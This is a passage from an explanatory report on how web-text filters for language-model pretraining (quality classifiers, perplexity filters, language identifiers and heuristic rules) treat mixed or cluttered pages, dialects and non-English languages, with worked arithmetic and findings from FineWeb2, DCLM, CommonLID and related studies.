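It is only approximate because a few word pairs straddle the joins between article and spam. If the threshold is 0, the article scores above it and the spam below, the page survives as long as *f* is no more than a / (a − s). With spam at −3:

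| Article's own raw score | Probability without spam | Largest share of spam it can carry | Spam allowed around a 600-word article |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 88% | 40% | 400 words |
| +1 | 73% | 25% | 200 words |
| +0.5 | 62% | 14% | 100 words |

All three articles would pass on a clean page. A slightly lower score for some style of writing may therefore have no effect until spam is present, when it can lead to many more removals. Suppose formal news reports score +2, informal local ones score +0.5, and half the pages of each kind are 25% spam. The classifier removes none of the formal reports and half of the informal ones. An audit that scored only clean text would show no difference in removal.

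The invented dam report has 60 words of gambling links, so the article itself must score at least +0.3 for the page to pass. With a stricter threshold of +1, the first article in the table could carry only 20% spam, and the last would fail even on a clean page. Spam written in fluent, explanatory prose might instead score higher than the article and raise the page's score.

No published experiment seems to have tested the effect of surrounding spam directly, by adding measured amounts of it to articles and scoring them again. The DCLM team suspected a related problem. Their random web pages came from an earlier version of their data, made with an extractor that removes more boilerplate. They suggest this may have helped, because fastText might otherwise have relied too much on boilerplate rather than the main content. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), on an Arabic model, reports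 that two fastText classifiers correctly identified no high-quality pages in Common Crawl's WET text, which keeps all the menus. This result could also be due to the sample having few good pages, since both classifiers still had high overall accuracy.

Scoring each line separately would avoid the averaging problem by keeping the article's lines and removing the spam. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) uses a language model to filter lines this way, but notes that line-level filtering takes much more computing. Gowtham and colleagues also argue that whole-page decisions like DCLM's systematically discard good content on noisy pages.

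### Perplexity filters

CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers published in 2020, has no examples of bad text. It trains a small language model on Wikipedia and measures how well that model predicts each page. The model assigns every word a probability, *p*, based on the words before it, and the page's perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If every word had a probability of 1 in 200, the perplexity would be 200. A low figure means the page reads like Wikipedia, at least word by word. A high figure can mean gibberish, but also slang, dialect or a topic that Wikipedia rarely covers.

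The logarithm of perplexity is an average over words, so spam affects it as it affects a fastText score. Suppose the limit is 400 and the spam has a perplexity of 5,000. A page whose article has a perplexity of 200 could contain about 22% spam and still pass, but with an article at 300 it could contain only about 10%. Highly repetitive spam may raise perplexity less if the model uses enough of the preceding text to predict the repeats.

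### What each filter treats as good text

The main classifiers differ most in their reference texts, the examples that define "good":

| Filter | Reference text | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's filter (2020) | Wikipedia, books, and pages linked from popular Reddit posts | Mostly high-scoring pages, plus some low-scoring ones at random |
| CCNet (2020) | Wikipedia | Pages in low, middle and high perplexity groups, for developers to choose from |
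| DCLM (2024) | Synthetic chatbot instructions and answers, and popular answers from a Reddit forum that explains things simply | The top 10% |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Web pages that a language model rated for educational value | Pages that score at least 3 out of 5 |

The pages linked from Reddit that were used to train GPT-3's filter are mostly news. OpenAI never released the original collection, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, examined a public recreation of it. They found that 1% of its web domains supplied 75% of its pages, and that the four largest sources were the BBC, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. Articles from a small Indonesian newspaper are unlikely to read much like articles from these outlets.

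*The FineWeb Datasets* describes how FineWeb-Edu's developers had Llama 3, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages, then trained a much smaller model to reproduce its ratings. Under the rating instructions, a page can earn its first point despite advertisements and its third with "some extraneous information", but the fourth requires "minimal irrelevant information". A cluttered page can therefore still pass a threshold of 3, but it would be much less likely to pass a threshold of 4.

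The model that takes less compute to run is not fastText, so the averaging formula doesn't apply to it exactly. It also takes in at most the first 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Gambling links below the dam report would probably have no effect, but a long menu above it could take up most of those tokens.

The ratings measure how useful a page is for teaching children, so the filter increases the share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics, and reduces the share on business, entertainment and travel. A report on a local dam dispute may score low because it isn't school material.

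Newer filters combine several ideas of quality. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes a family of small models, lists highly rated web pages, instruction data, real educational materials and synthetic textbooks among its good examples. *CuraWeb* scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removes it if any one score is too low. This cut the dataset from 34.2 billion pages to 23.2 billion. A real article mixed with spam can be removed for any of the four scores, and spam in the middle of the text could plausibly lower several of them at once.

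### Style changes the score even when the facts stay the same

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much presentation affects quality scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the original information, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from NVIDIA.

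After the rewrite, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with the other two. It rose in all 26 subject areas. With a threshold of 3, about 6% of pages passed FineWeb-Edu's classifier only after being rewritten, which is a large change for a filter that keeps less than 9% of FineWeb's text.

Style may not explain the whole increase. A model that restructures a web page is likely to drop menus and advertisements too, so part of the increase could come from removing clutter. Either way, a mixed page's score depends on more than the information it contains.

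Some of the problem starts with the language model that supplied the ratings. Three people rated each of 100 pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

### US school newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing such a filter scores highly. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description, using Wikipedia, books and the imitation Reddit collection as good text and a random sample of Common Crawl as the contrast. The rebuilt filter distinguished the two kinds of text with 91.7% accuracy. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers. All the sites used a common template, so differences in page design are unlikely to explain the results.

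They first compared 10,000 opinion pieces:

- Pieces entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and sports pieces scored 25 points higher.
- Pieces containing "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower.
- Each doubling of length added 9 points.

They then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared them with census and education data. Larger schools and schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas had higher scores, though each effect was modest after accounting for the others. A school's average score was one point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher. Schools in completely rural counties scored about 7 points lower than those in completely urban ones. Together, these factors explained only 14% of the variation between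 schools.

These are differences in scores, not removal rates, but a small difference can determine whether a page with spam passes the filter. Suppose a fastText classifier gave two clean 600-word articles probabilities of 60% and 53% of being high quality. If spam scored −3 in log-odds and the threshold were 0 (a probability of 50%), the first article would pass with up to 81 words of spam added, and the second with only 24.

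The filter's scores also matched other measures of quality poorly. The researchers found no significant difference in scores between 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. In 12,100 English-language exam essays, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

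The study covers one filter, and most developers have since moved to other reference texts. But its findings on topic and pronouns are a reason for caution when filtering first-person testimony or local reporting with any classifier.

### Sixteen filters and African American English

Deas and colleagues tested a wider range of filters on dialect. They used the dialect model from the C4 audit to select pages from RedPajama-v2, a large and lightly filtered web dataset. They compared pages labelled African American English with a probability of at least 0.8 with an equal number labelled White-aligned English. The 16 filters included DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers, a perplexity filter and several filters that used Wikipedia as their reference text.

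Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American English pages lower scores on average. The 13 were a language identifier, a toxicity detector, and 11 of the 14 quality filters. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as good text, so a formal reference text doesn't always lead to lower scores for this dialect.

The gap might not come from dialect alone. The African American English pages averaged 510 words and the White-aligned ones 785, and at least some filters give longer pages higher scores. The dialect labels are also poor in the probability range used here, 0.8 or more. Speakers of the dialect who read C4 pages in that range found its features in less than a third of them. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and artists' names, which a good filter should score low. The comparison also uses average scores, so it doesn't show how many pages each filter would remove.

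A second test used sources more clearly in African American English. Eleven of the 16 filters scored conversation transcripts higher than both song lyrics and tweets. This suggests that the type of text matters a great deal, but the test had no matching set of White-aligned transcripts, so it can't isolate the effect of dialect.

In the same study's counts, pages labelled African American English made up about 0.03% of a FineWeb sample but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, the part that its classifier kept. By this rough comparison, a page with that label was about 30 times less likely to be kept than the average page. Much of the removed text may be lyrics and celebrity gossip, which no one would expect in an educational dataset. Even so, a developer who trains mainly on FineWeb-Edu will have almost none of the dialect from the web.

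### Political leaning

Classifiers may favour one political side. GPT-3's filter learned from pages that Reddit users shared, and Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 43% of those users were liberal and 19% conservative. In one version of their analysis, school newspapers scored 1.1 points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of Republican vote in their county.

That result is weak evidence about viewpoint because it is based on how adults in a county voted, not on what the students wrote. Republican counties also tend to be rural, and once the analysis included the vote, rural location and home values no longer had a significant effect. The researchers consider wealth and geography a more plausible explanation than politics.

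Ceron and colleagues labelled the leaning of the documents themselves, but they compared finished datasets, not one dataset before and after filtering:

| Dataset | Quality classifier | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | No | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Yes, for its Common Crawl pages | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, main training data | Yes | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, later and more selective training data | Yes | 1.66 |

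RefinedWeb has the second-highest ratio, but it should have the lowest if classifiers strongly favoured left-leaning text. The datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to rule out a smaller effect. The Pile, for instance, consists mostly of books, papers and other sources outside Common Crawl. The labelling method also missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may all be higher.

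There is clearer evidence that some classifiers favour politics as a subject. School newspaper articles about elections scored well, and FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on history, culture and politics than FineWeb does. Neither finding shows whether classifiers treat a government's account of an event differently from its critics'. The AboutMe audit of English-language pages from different parts of the world provides better evidence on differences by region.

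### The case for quality classifiers

Classifiers catch junk that rules miss. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports that gambling, advertising and search-engine spam passed rule-based filters because it was grammatically correct. The team's first fastText classifier also discarded legitimate short texts. They retrained it on about 480,000 keep-or-discard labels from a slower, more accurate model, and it then matched that model's labels 94.4% of the time. This agreement is a practical success, but it doesn't prove that either model treats short articles fairly.

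Models also do better on tests after this kind of filtering. In the largest early study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models on different versions of C4 and The Pile. They filtered for quality with the classifier from Google's PaLM and GLaM, which treats Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as good text. Filtering improved performance on the tasks they tested, even though it left less text to train on. It also made the models produce more toxic text. One likely reason is that more toxic documents tended to have higher quality scores, with books scoring high on both toxicity and quality.

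*DataComp-LM* found larger gains a year later, but they depended on the reference text. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on the top 10% of pages according to four fastText classifiers. The scores are averages over 22 tasks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Reference text | Score |
|---|---|
| No classifier | 38.3 |
| Chatbot instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
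| Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit (similar to GPT-3's filter) | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages popular on Reddit | 34.7 |

The three older choices did worse than using no classifier. With better training settings, DCLM's chosen classifier raised the score by 4.4 points instead of 2.7. The usual defence of classifiers' biases is that the classifiers produce better models. That defence is therefore strong for DCLM's reference text but doubtful for the kind that Gururangan and colleagues studied.

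Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain why filtering can work without making the data resemble the reference text. An ideal classifier compares how likely a page is in the reference set with how likely it is in the ordinary crawl:

score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(crawl))

A page four times as likely to appear in the reference set as in the ordinary web scores 0.8, and one equally likely in both scores 0.5. A page can thus score high because it is unlike the ordinary web, even if it isn't typical of the reference set. In experiments with small models, stricter filtering usually improved answers to school science questions. But with some reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the reference text less well than models trained on unfiltered data.

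This partly supports the defence, because most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding bad text. The defence is weaker for mixed pages, because menus and advertisements are typical of the ordinary web and lower the score of any article that appears with them. The researchers also conclude that what the classifiers treat as quality is closer to similarity in style or subject than to general quality.

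Classifiers may improve test scores partly by favoring text that resembles the tests. *Gaperon* (2025), on a set of French and English models, describes a test in which 35 benchmark questions and their answers were hidden among 99,965 web pages, and four classifiers ranked everything. FineWeb-Edu's classifier consistently ranked the questions higher than the others did. In *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), the best result was 53.8%, from BETR, which deliberately selects pages similar to benchmark questions. DCLM's reference text scored 51.4%. Leaked answers don't explain DCLM's own gains, however. When its developers removed passages that matched two major benchmarks, scores on both rose slightly.

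Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised a model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 33% to 37%, and on a set of science questions from 46% to 57%. But it also made the model much worse at predicting informal language. Perplexity rose from 99 to 192 on tweets labelled White-aligned, and from 247 to 575 on tweets labelled African American English. Exam questions contain little of either kind of writing, so developers who choose a filter by exam scores won't notice the loss.

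## Pages not in English: language identification and filters designed for English

The quality classifiers in the last section mostly learned from English text. A page in Swahili, Tagalog or Hindi rarely reaches them, because language identification first removes it or sends it to a pipeline for its own language. Whether an article survives depends on how well the software recognises its language despite the clutter around it, and on whether developers have adapted the rules written for English to that language.

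### One label for a page or one for each line

Most pipelines identify languages with small models that look at short sequences of letters. The model divides a total score of 1 among all the languages it knows, and developers have set very different thresholds:

| Dataset | Languages | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | English only | 0.99 |
| RefinedWeb and FineWeb | English only | 0.65 |
| mC4, the multilingual version of C4 | 101 | 0.7 |
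| CCNet | Many | 0.5 |

These developers used different models, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but C4's is clearly very strict.

All of these datasets give each page a single label. OSCAR, a multilingual dataset built from WET files, instead labels each line separately, according to *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), an early audit of such datasets. In principle, line labels suit pages that mix languages. If a Swahili article has English menus, the Swahili paragraphs go into the Swahili data and the menus into the English data. But the model has very little evidence to judge a five-word line, and an article can lose a quotation in another language or a line made up mostly of names. A page label keeps the article in one piece, but the whole article is lost if that label is wrong.

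### English menus around a Swahili article

Websites often have English buttons and notices even when their articles are in another language. Suppose a Tanzanian news site publishes a 400-word article in Swahili, and the extractor leaves English menus, cookie notices and share buttons in the text. A fastText language identifier, like a fastText quality classifier, averages the evidence from the whole text, so the English words lower the Swahili score.

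Suppose the model only has to choose between English and the local language. The Swahili article alone has a raw score of +4, which converts to 98% Swahili, and the menus alone have −5. A Tagalog article of the same length has only +2 (88% Tagalog), because it quotes several officials in English. The table shows how much English clutter each article can carry before the filter removes it:

| Article | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.7 |
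|---|---|---|
| Swahili, 400 words | 320 words | 216 words |
| Tagalog with English quotations, 400 words | 160 words | 79 words |

These figures come from arithmetic rather than an experiment, and real identifiers choose among a hundred or more languages. They still show that pages in a language people often mix with English can contain less clutter before they fail language identification.

If the Swahili page has more than 320 words of English menus, its top language label becomes English. Lowering the threshold for Swahili would not keep the page in the dataset then, because the pipeline no longer counts it as Swahili. A better extractor such as trafilatura could, because it would probably remove most of the menus before language identification. A WET file would include them all.

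### Deliberate exclusion and accidental loss

C4 has almost no Swahili because its developers wanted an English dataset, so a removal rate of nearly 100% for Swahili pages doesn't show that the filter works badly. Loss is accidental when developers want Swahili text but their pipeline deletes a Swahili article.

A page can also be left out of both an English dataset and its multilingual companion. About 40% of the pages extracted from Common Crawl scored at least 0.65 for English and went on to FineWeb's later filters. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2 from the other 60%.

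On the invented figures above, a Swahili page with between 320 and about 420 words of English menus is more English than Swahili but scores below 0.65 for English, so FineWeb would reject it. FineWeb2 uses a different identifier, which might recognise the Swahili. If it also labelled the page English, the page would be lost, because FineWeb2 doesn't include English. An English article that scores only 0.6, as some English pages from Asia do, could be lost in the same way. With more than about 420 words of menus, the Swahili page would enter FineWeb as English and go through rules and classifiers designed for English.

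### How well identifiers work on web text

*CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used language identifiers on text from real web pages. More than eighty volunteers, mostly language-technology researchers who knew the languages, labelled text from Common Crawl and a related dataset, producing 373,230 labelled lines in 109 language varieties.

The main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall, as it does for extractors. For Swahili, precision is the share of lines labelled Swahili that are Swahili, and recall is the share of Swahili lines the identifier finds. The averages below give every language equal weight and include only languages the identifier was built to recognise. FLORES+ is a test set of clean, professionally translated sentences.

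| Identifier | CommonLID languages covered | F1 on CommonLID | F1 on FLORES+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLD2 | 68 | 79.3 | 87.8 |
| fastText (a 218-language version) | 74 | 72.6 | 92.2 |
| GlotLID | 96 | 68.6 | 96.5 |
| OpenLID-v2 | 76 | 68.0 | 90.4 |
| CLD3 | 55 | 66.2 | 71.5 |
| pyFranc | 70 | 61.3 | 80.4 |
| FUN-LangID | 86 | 57.8 | 86.2 |
| AfroLID (African languages) | 23 | 43.5 | 67.9 |

All eight language identifiers scored lower on CommonLID, a test of web text, than on FLORES+, which uses clean text. GlotLID, the one FineWeb2 uses, fell by 28 points. Messy text explains only part of the drop, because the two tests cover different languages. On another clean test, translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, three of the eight scored slightly or clearly lower than on CommonLID.

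The web scores may still be too high. The researchers found text for the volunteers using three existing identifiers and a dataset sorted by a fourth, so pages that all four had missed had little chance of entering the test. Filters had also removed short and noisy documents, which identifiers are most likely to mislabel.

Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. On a sample from all the test sets, OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, nearly matched GlotLID on 76 widely supported languages, with an F1 of 91.8 against 93.5. On African languages, it scored 66.6 against GlotLID's 90.6. That lead may be inflated because the tests included Bible text, which is also GlotLID's main training material for many rare languages.

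### "Related Articles" in Indonesian, Vietnamese and English

Boilerplate also confused the human labellers. Two or more volunteers labelled 67,625 of the lines, and they disagreed on 2,137 (3.2%). All 16 lines with four or more different labels were boilerplate. Different volunteers marked "Post a Comment" as Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese, Swahili or English, and "Related Articles" as Indonesian, Vietnamese or English.

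The volunteers surely knew that "Related Articles" is English, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues think they included the buttons because they highlighted the whole page while marking the article. The researchers removed the mislabelled English lines they found, but anyone who trains an identifier on whole pages could easily make the same mistake without noticing. A model that learns "Post a Comment" as Swahili might get better at recognising a Swahili article surrounded by English buttons, but it might also label English pages as Swahili.

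Several of the researchers' examples of GlotLID's errors look like clutter. The software labelled a list of football tags ("Champions League, Liverpool F.C., Real Madrid C.F.") as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and an English reference to boxing records as Scots. It labelled an Uzbek line about birthday messages, with a Russian view counter in the middle, as Hausa. Names, numbers and dates give few clues to a language, so the language of a short article is hard to identify when many such lines surround it.

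### Why rare languages lose real text and collect false text

The earlier audit had already found that many datasets for small languages contained little usable text. Kreutzer and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to check up to 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific collections in five public datasets. Fifteen of the samples had no correct sentence at all. OSCAR and mC4 are the two datasets in the audit that weren't made for translation:

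| | OSCAR (labels lines) | mC4 (labels pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Languages checked | 51 | 48 |
| Correct sentences, every language weighted equally | 87.2% | 72.4% |
| Correct sentences, languages weighted by size | 98.7% | 92.7% |
| Wrong language, every language weighted equally | 6.3% | 16.0% |
| Languages with no correct sentence | 7 | 0 |

The equal-weight figures are much lower because the worst problems were in the smallest languages. The comparison doesn't prove that line labels work better, since the volunteers checked different languages in each dataset and deliberately included the smallest ones. The standard was also lenient, because a menu item in the right language counted as "correct".

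Simple arithmetic explains why small languages collect so much false text. Suppose a language makes up a share *x* of the web. The false positive rate is the share of all other pages that the identifier wrongly assigns to that language. Then

precision = *x* · recall / (*x* · recall + (1 − *x*) · false positive rate)

In the CommonLID tests, GlotLID's average false positive rate across 1,351 languages was only 0.006%. Suppose it has that rate, and a recall of 95%, on a crawl of a billion pages:

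| Language's share of the web | Real pages found | False pages added | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47.5 million | 57,000 | 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 9,500 | 60,000 | 14% |

The identifier is equally accurate in both cases, but six out of seven pages in the rare language's dataset are not actually in that language. Developers can remove these pages by raising the score threshold, but this also removes pages that are in the language but score low, such as an article surrounded by English menus.

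An identifier can also miss a language completely. CLD3, which mC4 used, recognises 107 languages, so it must either ignore text in any other language or label it as one of the 107. GlotLID recognises about 1,880, but for many of them it was trained mainly on religious text, and Ortiz Suarez and colleagues cite evidence that it tends to select religious text from varied web pages.

The contents of FineWeb2 are consistent with that. In 1,320 of its 1,868 combinations of language and script (about 70%), more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Many small languages have little else online, so the identifier is probably not the only cause. But a local news report in such a language differs from most of the text the identifier was trained on, and menus in a more widely used language would make the report even harder to recognise.

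### Removing false text without losing the real text

FineWeb2's developers found about 2 terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language with around one million native speakers and few websites. Most of it was English and German. A second check, which required each page to contain at least two very common Dagbani words, unexpectedly failed to remove this text because its word list was full of English words. The developers had collected the list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles to translate later. After the developers cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the check removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

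They also made lists of words that appear almost exclusively in one language. A word qualified if at least 85% of its uses in their reference texts were in that language. When more than 10% of a language's documents contained none of its listed words, as happened in about a third of the 1,900 languages they examined, the pipeline removed those documents. Native speakers then checked samples in three languages:

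| Language | Documents really in the language, before | After | Real documents kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% | 97.8% |
| Gilaki (Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% | 95.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% | 88.6% |

This filter is lenient with mixed pages because it keeps any page with at least one listed word, even if the menus are in English. It worked very well for Bavarian, but for Moroccan Arabic it removed more than a tenth of the real documents, and about 96% of what it kept was still not Moroccan Arabic. Penedo and colleagues attribute this to the language identifier's training data, which represented Moroccan Arabic poorly.

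Nigerian Pidgin shares so many words with English that its word list was short, and the filter rejected too many real pages. The developers therefore also kept pages whose web addresses contained terms such as "pidgin", "naija" or ".ng". This saved Pidgin sports reports from removal, but whether a page is kept now depends partly on its address, so someone writing in Pidgin on a general blogging site would not benefit.

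### A separate threshold for each language

A fixed threshold treats languages unequally because the same identifier is naturally more confident about some than others. Penedo and colleagues therefore calculated one for each language from the scores of all the pages with that label:

threshold = median score − one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9

If a language's scores had a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the threshold would be 0.8. For a language with a median of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives 0.2, so the threshold would be 0.3.

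The researchers tested the formula on nine languages by training small models on data filtered at different thresholds. The removal figures below are partly estimates from the nearest thresholds they tested.

| Language | Formula's threshold | Data removed | Thresholds with the best test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.90 | 3–5% | 0.80 or higher |
| Thai | 0.90 | 3.5% | 0.90–0.96 |
| Arabic | 0.88 | 5% | 0.88–0.90 |
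| Turkish | 0.88 | 10–14% | 0.87 or higher |
| French | 0.82 | 12–15% | 0.75–0.93 |
| Chinese | 0.74 | 15–20% | 0.90–0.94 |
| Hindi | 0.68 | 20–25% | 0.48–0.56 |
| Telugu | 0.70 | 25% | 0.70 |
| Swahili | 0.30 | 64% | 0.19–0.54 |

The formula's threshold was in or very near the best range for seven of the nine languages. It was too strict for Hindi, where the best thresholds removed only 5–10% of the data, so it may discard 10–20% of the Hindi text for no benefit. However, the evidence for any exact threshold is weak. The Hindi models scored 9.8% in the best range and 9.3% near the formula's value, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

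Swahili has the lowest threshold and by far the highest removal rate. Its models scored 8.8% with no threshold, 10.9% at 0.3 and 11.6% at 0.544, so removing most of the data clearly helped. Much of the removed text was probably never Swahili, but some may have been Swahili articles with English clutter, which would also get low language-identification scores. The experiment doesn't show how much of each was removed, so someone would have to read a sample of the removed pages to find out.

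On this evidence, the older fixed thresholds weren't necessarily worse for Swahili models. CCNet's threshold of 0.5 falls inside the best range, though it would remove nearly 70% of the data, and mC4's 0.7 would remove even more.

### English rules in other scripts

Pages that pass language identification still have to pass heuristic rules, some of which make little sense outside English. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that punctuation rules fail in languages that don't mark the ends of sentences, and that word-length rules don't work in languages written without spaces.

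C4 keeps only lines that end in English punctuation. Hindi sentences usually end in a vertical stroke and Chinese ones in a small circle, while Thai writers normally use no full stop. Unchanged, the rule would delete nearly every line of a clean article in these languages. mC4 avoids the problem by instead requiring at least three lines of 200 characters or more. Like jusText's length limits, this rule is much stricter for Chinese, and a Chinese news brief with short paragraphs would fail it.

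A program that splits text at spaces would treat a whole Chinese sentence or paragraph as one word. It might count a 12-paragraph article as little more than 12 words, far below Gopher's 50-word minimum. The same problem occurs in Thai, Lao, Khmer, Burmese and Japanese.

Gopher's rules require an average word length of 3 to 10 characters. Chinese text averages far more than that if the program doesn't split it into words, and less if it does, because most Chinese words have only one or two characters. German text tends toward the upper limit because its words are longer than English ones.

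A clean Swahili article contains none of the eight common English words that one of Gopher's rules checks for, so the unmodified rule would delete it. A Swahili article with English menus might pass, because the menus could contain them.

FineWeb2 first splits text into words, using software made for each language where it exists. For other languages, it uses software made for a related language, such as Italian for Sicilian and Neapolitan. This lets the pipeline keep the 50-word minimum for every language, although the count is only as accurate as the software used. The pipeline then makes a list of common words for each language from that language's Wikipedia, or from other reference text if it has no Wikipedia.

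### Setting the other limits automatically

Penedo and colleagues compared several ways of converting English limits on things like word length and line endings into suitable limits for other languages. They trained 207 small models, one for almost every combination of method, group of rules and test language. They left out any method if a single rule would remove more than 75% of some language's data, or if the rules removed nothing. The unchanged English limits failed this check for two of the three groups of rules.

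These methods worked best:

| Rules | How FineWeb2 sets the limit | Average share of data removed |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb's rules on line endings and line length | Reject the most extreme 10% of the language's Wikipedia | 40% |
| Gopher's rules on word length and alphabetic text | Reject the same share of the language's Wikipedia as the English limit rejects in English | 47% |
| Gopher's rules on repetition | Place the limit as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English limit is from the English average | 26% |

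The percentages are averages over the nine test languages, with each group of rules applied separately. They are high even though the limits suit each language, and Wikipedia may be part of the reason. Its articles have a clean, consistent layout, while ordinary web pages have leftover menus and link lists, so a limit that rejects only 10% of Wikipedia will reject a much larger share of ordinary pages. The method corrects for differences between languages but not for differences in clutter, so a newspaper would still lose more articles if websites in its language were messier.

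FineWeb2's adapted filtering rules raised test scores in all nine languages, and models trained on the finished dataset beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. Five of the 14 were not used to design the pipeline, which makes the result more convincing. In some languages, a dataset that specialists had designed by hand produced better results than FineWeb2. The developers acknowledge that their tests don't measure bias or diversity, so the scores can't show whether the rules remove some kinds of writing more often than others.

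### An Arabic pipeline built for one language

*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* describes a specialised effort to find Arabic web pages. Arabic is the sixth most spoken language, but only about 0.6% of the pages that Common Crawl released in early 2025 contained it. Running a language identifier on every page would be wasteful, so the team first narrows the search.

Since about mid-2018, Common Crawl has recorded up to three detected languages for each page. The team selects pages that list Arabic among the three, then runs a second identifier, Lingua, to confirm that Arabic is the main language. For older crawls, it selects pages that contain any of the ten most frequent Arabic letters before running Lingua. The top-three check would keep an Arabic article with mostly English menus, because Arabic would still be among the detected languages. The Lingua check is more likely to remove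 such a page, because Arabic must be its main language.

The choice of extractor greatly affects how much clutter is left at that point. On 10,000 Arabic pages, resiliparse returned 2.76 times as many words as trafilatura. The reported averages imply that trafilatura returned text from only about 9,000 of the pages, so it may have lost some articles in producing cleaner text. Models trained on trafilatura's text scored 34.03%, compared with 33.60% for resiliparse and 33.39% for WET. These gaps are small, since the scores of three models the team trained on different samples of its final dataset had a standard deviation of 0.35 points.

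The team then applied the rules from C4, Gopher and FineWeb in stages and trained a model on 25 billion tokens from each:

| Filters applied to the Arabic text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None after extraction | 33.61% |
| Site blocking and C4's rules | 34.00% |
| Gopher's and FineWeb's rules as well | 33.65% |
| Deduplication as well | 34.03% |
| A fastText quality classifier as well | 34.29% |
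| An educational classifier instead of fastText | 34.70% |

Together, the rules raised the score by only 0.04 points, which is effectively no improvement. FineWeb2's developers found clearer benefits from filtering Arabic text, but they trained on 14 times as much text and adjusted the limits for each language. The Tahakom result still suggests that developers could relax the rules for Arabic and keep more mixed pages with little loss in model performance, at least for small models and with a good extractor.

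The researchers acknowledge that strict filtering inevitably removes some valuable content, such as informative text in irregular layouts, which can fail the rules after the extractor mishandles it. They consider the loss small and worthwhile, but don't measure it.

Their educational classifier shows another way that English can influence an Arabic dataset. To create training examples, they had a language model rate Arabic pages using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, which they tried in both English and Arabic. On the same 10,000 pages, the Arabic version gave lower scores. They chose the English version because the model followed it better. Some pages would therefore count as high or low quality depending only on the language of the instructions.

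### The same pipeline in six European languages

Idahl and colleagues found that FineWeb2's pipeline also produced quite different mixtures of text in different languages. They compared the German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish and Finnish text using propella-1, a family of small language models they built to label documents by 18 properties, such as writing quality, educational value and commercial bias. Commercial bias and density of information varied most between languages, while educational value and signs of reasoning varied less.

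The researchers think these differences probably reflect what people publish in each language, not the pipeline. That is plausible, since the share of shopping pages probably differs between the Finnish and Spanish webs. But their comparison can't confirm it, because they examined only documents that the filters had kept. FineWeb2 also sets different limits for each language, so the filters could have contributed to the differences. propella-1 may also judge some languages more strictly than others, and the researchers note that their samples for individual languages may be too small to detect this.

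Whatever the cause, they conclude that a single quality threshold could be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others. The differences could be larger between, say, German and Swahili than among these six European languages, which all have well-developed web industries.

One of the 18 properties estimates how much of a document is real content and how much is navigation, on a five-step scale from "complete content" to "minimal content". This could be very useful for studying mixed pages. FineWeb2's data is available from both before and after its heuristic rules were applied, so an auditor could label both versions and compare removal rates for equally cluttered pages in different languages. That would help show whether a language loses more pages because its websites are messier or because the rules treat it unfairly.

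### Viewpoint within a language

None of these studies measured whether filters remove some viewpoints more than others within a language. CommonLID and *Quality at a Glance* measured whether text had the right language label. The FineWeb2 and Tahakom experiments measured how well models did on tests, and propella-1's 18 properties don't include political position.

Researchers could take all the Swahili pages about one dispute from the two published versions of FineWeb2, have Swahili speakers label each page's position, and compare the share of pages the rules removed for each position. They would still miss pages that the language identifier had failed to recognize as Swahili.

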